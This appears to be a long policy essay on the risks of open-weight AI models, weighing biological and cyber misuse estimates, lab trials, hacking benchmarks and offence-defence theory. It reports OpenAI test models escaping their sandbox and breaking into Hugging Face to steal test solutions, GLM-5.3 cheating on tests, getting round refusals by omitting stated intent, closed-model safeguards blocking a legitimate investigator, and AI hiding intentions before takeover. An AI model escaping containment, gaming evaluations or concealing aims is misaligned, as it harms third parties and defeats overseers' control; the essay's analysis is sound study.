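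His 90% range for the higher risk runs from 0.15% to 13% a year, so the danger could be hardly greater than today's or it could be intolerable. Six experts and five superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of prediction) made their own estimates with the same model. Their medians were 0.6% a year and 8,000 expected deaths. The scenario has no extra safeguards and covers AI in general, including closed models. Only laboratory trials can show whether any AI model helps novices as much as the scenario assumes.

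A larger survey got broadly similar percentages. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. "Human-caused" presumably includes states and accidents, so these figures should be higher than Righetti's for lone attackers.

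Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated the harm from open weights directly in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (June 2025). He estimated that releasing models able to help amateurs significantly with biological weapons would cause around 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than keeping them closed with good safeguards. If closed models are easy to trick, the release adds fewer deaths.

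Greenblatt's main inputs are COVID-19's death toll of about 30 million and his view that open models at this level would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year. But a 0.1% increase gives 30,000 expected deaths a year, and reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33%.

Either of two effects could explain the gap, but Greenblatt doesn't put a number on them. He stresses that pandemic deaths are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few extremely bad outcomes account for much of the average. If the average engineered pandemic would be worse than COVID-19, the expected toll is higher than 30,000. He also worries that a well-publicised early attack could inspire others, as mass shootings have in the United States. His figure is best read as "tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand".

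| Estimate | Added chance per year | Deaths if it happens | Added expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti, lone attackers | about 0.9 percentage points | about 2.5 million | 12,000 |
| Expert survey, any human cause | 1.2 percentage points | 100,000 | not given |
| Greenblatt, open models | a little over 0.1 percentage points | about 30 million | 100,000 |

(Righetti's figures are medians from a simulation, so they do not multiply exactly.)

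Greenblatt's expected toll is about eight times Righetti's, even though he assumes a much smaller increase in the chance of a pandemic, because he expects a pandemic to kill far more people. Policymakers who want to know whether open models are dangerous may therefore learn more from studying how bad an engineered epidemic could get than from counting would-be terrorists.

One commenter on Greenblatt's post argued that there are too few such people for the estimate to be right. The security expert Bruce Schneier once ran a contest for ideas about how terrorists could do great damage cheaply, and received plenty. Yet terrorists hardly ever try to maximise damage, which suggests that the desire for mass killing is rarer than the means. The reply was that potential bioterrorists are indeed few, but it is hard to be confident that there won't be a few slightly competent attempts, which would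 be enough to support a probability this low. Another commenter thought 0.1% was too low.

### Why Greenblatt did not oppose release

Greenblatt values each life at $1 million to $10 million and estimates the yearly damage at $100 billion to $1 trillion. He doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He would consider release harmful on balance if nothing else were at stake.

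Greenblatt's answer changes because of the risk that AI systems escape human control. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open models let researchers outside the big companies study and retrain capable systems, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He thinks these two effects reduce the risk of takeover enough to outweigh the deaths from biological attacks.

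With a world population of about eight billion, 20% is 1.6 billion deaths. A year of open release would make up for 100,000 deaths if it reduced that number by just one part in 16,000.

But an effect that small could easily be in the opposite direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open models also help outsiders make AI more capable, which he considers probably bad. If release raised the overall risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, it would cause twice as many expected deaths as he estimates for biological attacks alone. His conclusion therefore depends on his judgement of the direction of a very small effect, and he says he has not fully justified it.

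One reader also objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models of the time and worked mostly with much smaller ones. If so, developers could release only the small models without losing much safety research.

Protection from tyranny is a minor part of his reasoning. He mentions that greater public awareness would reduce the risk of people using AI to carry out a coup. This benefit comes from people knowing what AI can do, which they might learn without holding the weights.

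Greenblatt did not campaign for release either. He calls it "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain, and regards publishing such a model as an aggressive step for a company to take on its own. He advised people who, like him, worry most about takeover not to use their political influence to fight supporters of open weights. He expected to change his mind about release once models could speed up AI research substantially, perhaps by half, or could copy themselves and survive without human help. The open models of late 2026 are much closer to having these abilities than the ones he was writing about.

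### Whether small disasters would come first

Scott Alexander also declines to campaign against open weights, but for a different reason. He argued in Astral Codex Ten in August 2026 that the public hates preparing for dangers but loves reacting to them, as it did after the September 2001 attacks and during COVID-19. In his view, people who call for restrictions too early use up goodwill and lose. He would therefore act in advance only against dangers where the first warning comes too late.

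He thinks a takeover by a superintelligent AI is such a danger, because the AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. He doesn't think criminal misuse is one, because criminals would use open models for many smaller crimes first. He expects hacking to cause billions of dollars of damage and provoke a ban before biological attacks become very deadly. Until then, he thinks supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that good uses can contain the bad ones.

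Alexander's own counterargument is that biological attacks may be too rare to give a warning in time. START recorded 28 biological attacks and attempts in 35 years, or about 0.8 a year. If they arrive at random, the chance of none in t years is e^(−0.8t). Suppose AI takes one year to go from doubling the effect of an attack to multiplying it a thousandfold. The chance of no attempt in that year is 45%, and if AI takes only six months, it is 67%. Alexander replies that better tools will probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier. If AI tripled the number of attempts, the chance of no warning would fall to 9% over one year and 30% over six months.

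Even these figures make his argument look somewhat stronger than it is. An attempt works as a warning only if it alarms people and investigators can show that AI helped. No general ban on open models has followed the eleven plots that ICCT counted, though a killing would presumably alarm people more than a plot. A US ban also would not stop Chinese developers from publishing open models.

The larger problem is that a ban on new releases would leave existing copies in circulation. Suppose that when governments impose the ban, the existing open models add 0.33% a year to the chance of a pandemic, the figure needed for Greenblatt's 100,000 deaths. If that risk stays the same, the chance of at least one such pandemic over the next 20 years is 6.4%. The annual risk might grow because, as Greenblatt points out, scientists will design more dangerous viruses over time and some of that knowledge will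 become public. An old model could then help an attacker do something that was impossible when its developer released it.

Even a late ban could make the largest models much harder to use, because they need a rack of servers and governments could forbid cloud companies to run them. It would do little about a model small enough to run on a laptop.

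## What one person with an open model can do

Righetti estimates that AI could raise the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker to 1%. This assumes that AI makes eleven times as many science graduates able to make a virus. If the real increase is much smaller, so is the risk, however many malicious people have the model. Whether one person with a model is enough to cause an epidemic therefore depends mostly on how much the model adds to that person's abilities.

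### What an attack needs

To kill a great many people, an attacker needs intent, knowledge, materials, hands-on skill, some computing power, and enough time before anyone notices. Misuse as a whole is a best-shot problem, but a single attack is more like a weakest-link problem, since it fails if any one of these is missing.

| Need | What a model supplies for a biological attack | What a model supplies for a cyberattack |
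|---|---|---|
| Intent | Nothing | Nothing |
| Knowledge | A great deal | Nearly all of it |
| Materials | Advice only | Most of them, because the materials are mainly code |
| Hands-on skill | Advice, but the person does the work | The model can do the work itself |
| Computing power | Nothing; running the model uses some | Nothing; running the model uses more |
| Time undetected | Private answers, but purchases and a laboratory can still attract attention | Private preparation, but the victim may notice the break-in |

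An example with invented numbers shows how the obstacles a model leaves in place limit its effect. Suppose a person who wants to start an epidemic has a 10% chance of acquiring the knowledge, a 30% chance of getting the materials, a 5% chance of mastering the laboratory work and a 50% chance of staying unnoticed. If these chances are independent, the person has about a 1 in 1,300 chance of success. A model that supplied all the knowledge would raise that tenfold, to about 1 in 130, and could raise it further only by helping with another step. If it also raised the chance of mastering the laboratory work to 50%, the chance of success would be about 1 in 13.

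The chances are probably not independent, because someone who understands the work is also likely to be better at the rest of it. Even so, a model's ability to teach practical skills matters at least as much as its knowledge of biology.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant kinds of laboratory work. In the summer of 2025 the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half could also use the best models then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that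 normally catch dangerous requests.

The volunteers worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The volunteers got no instructions, so they had to work out a method and pick the right supplies from a list that included useless ones. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

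The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Combining all the results, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI slightly reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

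The models were least useful for assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the three central tasks. So few people in either group finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds.

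The results still allow a rough check of the estimate by Righetti, who co-authored the trial. For the three central tasks together, the best estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.3, with an upper limit of about 2.4. In Righetti's scenario, AI multiplies it by 11. He puts the yearly risk without AI at 0.15%. If AI raised that risk in the same proportion as it raised success in the trial, the risk would reach about 0.2%, or 0.35% at the upper limit, instead of his 1%.

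The volunteers had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and they never had to combine the tasks into one project. A lone attacker would have to set up a laboratory, obtain the materials and combine the tasks, all without attracting attention. But an attacker could also spend years on the work instead of eight weeks, start with more training, and use a much better model.

### What has changed since mid-2025

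While the trial was running, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model in years. Before the release in August 2025, OpenAI's researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They wanted to find out what a malicious user with the weights might achieve. Testing the original model would not have shown this, because it was trained to refuse harmful requests.

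Zhang reports that on a test of practical know-how and troubleshooting in biology, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, which were already public, did about as well. The best models were within five points of the estimated score of human experts. OpenAI concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities, but published the weights.

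The gpt-oss study is out of date as a guide to present risk, but its results are still a useful warning about written tests. Models came close to experts on questions about laboratory work in the same summer that novices with comparable models completed no more of that work than novices without them. An expert can spot a bad answer and ask a better question, but a novice often can't. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that the model could turn a beginner into a competent virologist.

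Developers have become less confident that newer models are safe. In February 2026 Anthropic said that after extensive testing it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. It warned that existing methods might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger. This is only indirect evidence about lone attackers, because a state programme already has the laboratories and trained staff that an individual lacks.

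Open models have since passed the ones in the trial. The last model the volunteers received came out in August 2025. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). On a set of difficult science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5%, not far below the 83.0% of Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's strongest models.

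GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than the American models that CAISI tested. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows only how readily the model answers. Users can remove an open model's refusals anyway.

An open model now supplies much of the knowledge, but it is less clear whether it also supplies enough practical skill. Hong and colleagues note that newer biology tools make far fewer errors with genetic sequences, and such errors were one of the main things that held their volunteers back. They also caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. Repeating the trial with current models would be more informative than another written test.

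### How well open models can hack

Hacking needs no laboratory, so a model can do most of the work itself. CAISI measured GLM-5.2's hacking ability with two tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to build the most powerful attack it can from each of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. Its score is the share of possible signs of success that it achieves. The other test, CTF-Archive, consists of 285 difficult hacking puzzles.

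| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2% | 65.6% |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 hacked about as well as a closed model released four months earlier. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering flaws. Those skills are different from turning a flaw into a working attack, so the findings are compatible.

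In *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), Irregular, which tests AI models for security risks, found that GLM-5.2 had solid technical skills but completed none of the test's long attack scenarios. Closed models did better on those scenarios. Irregular attributed the difference more to GLM-5.2's difficulty sustaining effort across many dependent steps than to any lack of technique.

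In CAISI's tests of its safeguards, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 requests that had an openly malicious purpose, even when the testers tried well-known tricks to get round its refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose, so a criminal could avoid a refusal by leaving out the reason for asking.

In August, Z.ai announced a stronger model, GLM-5.3, but held back the weights for two weeks so that selected security partners could test them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, 2026). Anthropic's September assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could. Five months earlier, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's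 safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic concluded that GLM-5.3 significantly increases what malicious actors can do, though it also helps defenders.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this conclusion. CAISI, which does not sell models, also assessed GLM-5.3 in September and ranked it the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The comparison of safeguards matters less than it appears from the figures, because even perfect refusals would mainly have inconvenienced careless or unskilled criminals.

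Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* that Irregular later tested GLM-5.3 as well and had some success with multistage attacks. The newer model also broke instructions in some tests, which is a reason to be careful with its scores.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, gave the best-known reply to the warnings. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, its weights had been public for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Lambert did expect more cyberattacks, but as an acceleration of an existing problem.

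A wave of serious software flaws followed in October. One was in PHP, a programming language that a large share of websites depend on. An attacker could use the flaw to take over the computer behind any site that had not installed the fix (Mowshowitz, 2026, *The Hackening*). At the end of the month, Lambert returned to the subject in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely stands by the argument but admits being nervous about it, and thinks "fine" may have been the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period.

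The October flaws are poor evidence against him, partly because researchers found the PHP flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, and reported it so that it could be fixed. The quiet month after GLM-5.3's release is also poor evidence for him, because a criminal who finds a new flaw has good reason to keep it secret. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Joshua Saxe, formerly Meta's technical lead for AI security, expects this kind of hidden discovery.

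Lambert also points out that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who opened it in Firefox. To do harm with it, a criminal would still have to put the site online, get people to visit it, and find something worth stealing.

### Many limited losses or one enormous one

Even a very capable hacker usually causes harm one victim at a time. Each company has its own network, backups and valuables, so robbing a second company takes more work, and the loss is roughly limited to what each victim has. Most hackers also want money, so they want their victims to stay in business and pay. Saxe expects criminals to use modified open models to run long romance and investment frauds with little human supervision. These frauds could ruin a great many people, but each victim would have to be deceived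 separately.

An infectious disease spreads without further effort from the attacker, whether the outbreak ends after ten cases or reaches every country. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, new cases in the twentieth round of infection.

Total losses from hacking therefore mostly follow the sum rule, while an engineered pandemic follows the best-shot rule. If police stop nine of ten hackers who are each about to steal $10 million, the loss falls from $100 million to $10 million. If they stop nine of ten people who are each about to start the same pandemic, the pandemic still happens.

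The two kinds of loss can have the same yearly average and still be very different to deal with. A thousand independent attacks a year that cost $1 million each add up to $1 billion, and the total would rarely be far from that. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster also averages $1 billion a year, but in almost every year the loss is zero. Insurers can price the first kind of loss, and governments can see it growing and change the rules. With the second kind, they may have nothing to react to until it is too late.

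Some cyberattacks spread by themselves. In 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that got into companies through Ukrainian accounting software and then copied itself from machine to machine. The White House estimated that it did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. Flaws in widely used software, such as PHP, make this kind of attack easier. Mowshowitz describes a conference in October 2026 where several people advised one another to prepare for interruptions to power, water and supplies.

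An attack like that could kill people, for example by shutting down hospitals during a cold winter. But the podcast ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now* notes that experts have predicted a "cyber Pearl Harbor" since the early 2000s and it has never happened. Even NotPetya, which was the work of a state, stopped when engineers disconnected and rebuilt the machines, and there is no equivalent way to restore an infected population.

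For these reasons, only a pandemic fully fits the asymmetry argument. Hacking with open models may well do more harm in an ordinary year, and that could be a good reason to restrict a release. But this is a familiar kind of harm, which grows as more criminals get better tools, and it doesn't usually depend on one malicious person being enough to cause it.

### The hardware a lone attacker needs

Someone who downloads the weights still needs hardware to run them. GLM-5.3 uses the same 700-billion-parameter base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at one byte per parameter, which takes about 700 gigabytes of memory for the weights alone. It used rented data-centre chips, including Nvidia's H200, which has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights would fill five H200s.

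When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, Lambert argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open weight fearmongering* that people overlook the computing power and software needed to turn a downloaded file into a working system. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* likewise concludes that well-resourced actors pose most of the risk from the largest open models, because running and retraining these models takes money and expertise. Z.ai, one of the framework's two authors, publishes such models.

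Hardware limits attackers less than it might seem, because they can rent it by the hour, although renting leaves a payment record and gives the cloud company a chance to notice. Models also improve without getting bigger. GLM-5.2 completed none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's test, but a few months later GLM-5.3, built on a base model of the same size, managed some multistage attacks.

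Developers also release cheaper versions of their models. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 Flash within seven weeks of announcing GLM-5.3. The blog post *a year to fix security* (2026) warns that this release lets anyone get a cheap model capable of dangerous hacking, though Flash is presumably less capable than the full model.

How much computing power an attacker needs also depends on the attack. CAISI allowed up to 300 turns for a single attempt to build an attack on a browser, and a hacker might run thousands of attempts. The novices in the biology trial sent their models an average of 23 messages a day. Over eight weeks, the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A machine that handled only five tokens a second would get through that many in about 78 hours. Rules that made large amounts of computing power harder to rent would therefore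 hinder hackers much more than people seeking biology advice.

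## Whether defenders with the same models can stop a lone attacker

The main reply to the asymmetry argument, made in Nvidia's open letter and by Mark Zuckerberg, is that defenders can use the same models as attackers. This reply is strongest for software, where attackers are few and defenders include every bank, hospital, software company and volunteer programmer. A programmer who publishes a fix protects everyone who installs it. If the reply is right, holding back good models hurts defenders most.

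The legal scholar Peter Swire earlier made a similar argument about software, that publishing a program's code helps defenders more than hackers because flaws are hard to hide anyway and programmers who learn of one will repair it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recounts his contrast with an army, which keeps the locations of its land mines secret because outsiders could teach it little. In Open Forum, Wroe objects that the comparison with open-source software misses the point, because security experts worry about deliberate misuse of open models, not bugs in them. He is right that publishing a model's weights doesn't make that model harder to misuse, but his objection doesn't address supporters' other claim, that people will use the model to repair flaws in other software.

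### How the balance shifts when both sides do more

The offence-defence balance is how much harm a capability lets attackers do compared with how much it lets defenders prevent. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio of spending. If a state must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1.

In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, but a wall twice as long can close the border. Doubling both sides' budgets would therefore help the defender.

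They apply the idea to software with a simple model. A system has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds and repairs D. The attacker can then expect to have A × (N − D)/N flaws that still work. With 100 flaws, the results are:

| Flaws the defender finds | Working flaws if the attacker finds as many | Working flaws if the attacker finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
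| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

In this model, more searching by both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half the flaws, and the defender after that. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern wherever attackers can exploit gaps at first and defenders can eventually cover everything. An open-weight AI model that makes everyone better at finding flaws could therefore make software less safe for a while, even if it eventually makes it safer.

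The last column is closer to the case of a lone attacker, who can do much less searching than all the defenders together. When the defenders have found 90 of the 100 flaws and the attacker has found nine, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the nine still works, and one may be enough to get in. Outnumbering the attackers greatly reduces the average damage, but it doesn't reliably keep a single attacker out until the defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

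The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If both use the same AI, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender. This is a good technical reason to give defenders the same AI that attackers have. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear and that defenders fix each flaw as soon as they find it. The last assumption looks especially doubtful after 2026.

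### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

Finding a flaw is a best-shot outcome for defenders, because only one of them has to find it. Installing the fix is more like a weakest-link outcome, because an attacker may need only one unpatched computer. If a company has 500 computers and each independently has a 99% chance of being patched, the chance that all of them are patched is less than 1%.

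AI has greatly increased the number of security flaws that people find. By 13 November, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly recorded flaws in 2026, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Another count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to AI-assisted searches.

Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, down from the 1.9% that VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) gives for the first half of 2025. But the share falls whenever researchers record more flaws that nobody would bother to attack, even if attacks continue as before. The Next Web reports that the number of exploited flaws rose 10% in six months, while the number of published flaws rose 45%. This slower growth in exploited flaws is evidence against the most alarming forecasts, though the figures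 include only attacks that somebody noticed.

The time defenders have to react is shrinking. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. The rating agency Moody's found that known exploited flaws take a median of 87 days to patch (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The attack and patching figures come from different sets of flaws, but they suggest that the typical attack came about a month after the typical patch in 2025 and now comes at roughly the same time.

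Publishing a fix protects people who install it promptly but may put others in more danger, because an attacker can compare the program before and after the fix to work out what was wrong. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025, as Greig (2026) reports in *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. Google's researchers attribute the rise to quick attacks on flaws that already had a fix, and think attackers may be using AI to make these comparisons.

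Many organisations are slow to adopt new tools, and a better AI model will not help a town hall that doesn't use it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the defenders' long-run advantage in Garfinkel and Dafoe's theoretical model depends on companies investing in defence.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, fixes have lagged far behind findings. Since April 2026 the company has given selected partners its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. It also reports flaws to the maintainers of open-source programs, who are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger of these reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined the ledger as of 2 November, when Anthropic claimed 37,966 findings and had made 7,349 public. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers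 Few Fixes*, reports that 5,276 remained after VulnCheck removed duplicates and withdrawn reports. Of these, the ledger listed 217 as fixed and another 4,866 as reported to maintainers, and Anthropic had not yet reported the other 193. The ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes in two months.

The 217 fixes understate what the project has achieved. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger leaves out whatever partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and repair in their own products. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in open-source projects, about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The company says it has fixed more than 18,000 issues in its own systems, where it controls the code and can pay engineers to do the work.

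Defenders are limited mainly by how many possible flaws people can check. In October Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. It has since sent thousands of unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, so the maintainers have to do the checking. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had assessed 25 and found that 19 were not security flaws and six were minor.

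Unrepaired flaws don't stay secret either, and criminals could find them. The number of duplicates in Anthropic's ledger rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. Some may be repeat findings by Anthropic itself, but VulnCheck had warned that others would find the same flaws if they went unrepaired for long.

Giving more people models that find flaws would lengthen this queue. Open models could shorten it only if people also used them to check reports and to write and test fixes. Since late October curl has discussed its less serious flaws in public so that more people can help assess and repair them. This supports the argument that many defenders are better than a few, but curl gets its extra helpers by publishing the reports, and those helpers could use open or closed models.

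### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. The attack started with a test at OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) wanted to measure how well its models could hack, so it ran them with fewer refusals and without the usual filters. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger prototype meant only for internal research. The test, ExploitGym, contains 898 tasks based on real software flaws, which the models had to turn into working attacks.

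OpenAI had cut the test environment off from the internet except for a service that let the models install software packages. The models found an unknown flaw in that service and used it to get online. They worked out that Hugging Face might have the test's solutions, broke into its systems with stolen credentials and other unknown flaws, and took solutions from its database. OpenAI says all the evidence suggests that the models were only trying to do well on the test.

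The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The agents took about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out suspicious signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. They found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models.

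To find out what the intruder had done, Hugging Face's staff first turned to closed commercial models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They had to submit large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials or attack data left the company.

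Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI found the break-out from its test environment on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials found in the investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. OpenAI realised only then that its own models had carried out the attack, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026).

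In an earlier post, *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (2026), the programmer Simon Willison argues that restrictions on closed models may be making people less safe, because defenders have to obey them while attackers can use open models and remove any restrictions on them. The incident supports part of this argument. Safeguards on closed models hindered an honest defender during an emergency, and an open model weaker than the attacker's was good enough for the investigation.

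But by the time Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in, the agents already had the solutions. A quick investigation is valuable when an intruder has stolen passwords that the company can replace, but much less so when the harm is irreversible. Hugging Face also has its own hardware and AI experts on staff, which most victims lack. And the attackers were closed models that OpenAI was testing, so the incident doesn't show how many attacks open models will add.

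Closed providers can also deal with the refusals by vetting defenders in advance and giving them fuller access. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to such a programme. This works well for a known company that applies before it needs help, but it is less useful to a small or foreign organisation that the provider has never heard of.

Hugging Face advised defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready to run on their own machines before an attack, and said that the incident was no argument against safeguards on closed models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, went further, saying that the incident proved the need for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". A single incident can't prove that, and Hugging Face's business depends on open models.

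### Defence against an engineered virus

Amodei's example of biology is the hardest case for the argument that defenders with the same models can stop an attacker, because AI might speed up the attack much more than the defence. In January 2020 Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the months in between, so an AI that designed a perfect vaccine instantly would have saved about two days.

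If 1,000 people have a virus and the number of infections doubles every week, it passes eight billion after 23 weeks. Real epidemics slow as people become immune or stay at home, but a vaccine that takes eleven months would still come too late for a great many people.

Better AI may also help defenders less in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) considers whether defenders with the best models can protect everyone from attackers with weaker ones. As a counterexample, it suggests that a model that predicts how proteins behave might fail to find a cure for a poison designed by a somewhat weaker model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biosecurity. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders win by covering every gap, but they can't stockpile a vaccine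 against every virus that someone might make.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes defences that don't depend on knowing the virus in advance. In 2023 he called for "defensive acceleration", meaning faster development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. Against biological threats, he wants filters, ventilation and ultraviolet light to clean indoor air, and cheap tests to detect outbreaks early. He also wants scientists to develop vaccines openly, so that many manufacturers can produce them.

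These defences can work without being perfect, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Suppose each person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air prevents half of those infections, and early detection lets people isolate in time to prevent 40% of the rest, the average falls to 3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 and the outbreak dies out. One school without air filters doesn't undo the protection everywhere else. This differs from cybersecurity, where one unpatched computer can let a hacker into a whole company.

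The threshold can be very high, though. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, roughly as with measles, the measures have to prevent more than 93% of infections. Cleaner air also does little against a disease that spreads by touch.

Amodei's point that defence takes years applies to Buterin's programme too, because enough buildings have to be fitted out, but that work can start before anyone attacks. In 2025 Buterin added that an AI capable of rebuilding the world's industry within a few years could install filters, lamps and sensors just as fast. That is a reasonable reply to people who fear an extremely powerful AI, but it is less reassuring about a lone attacker, who might succeed with a much weaker model before landlords and governments agree on who should pay.

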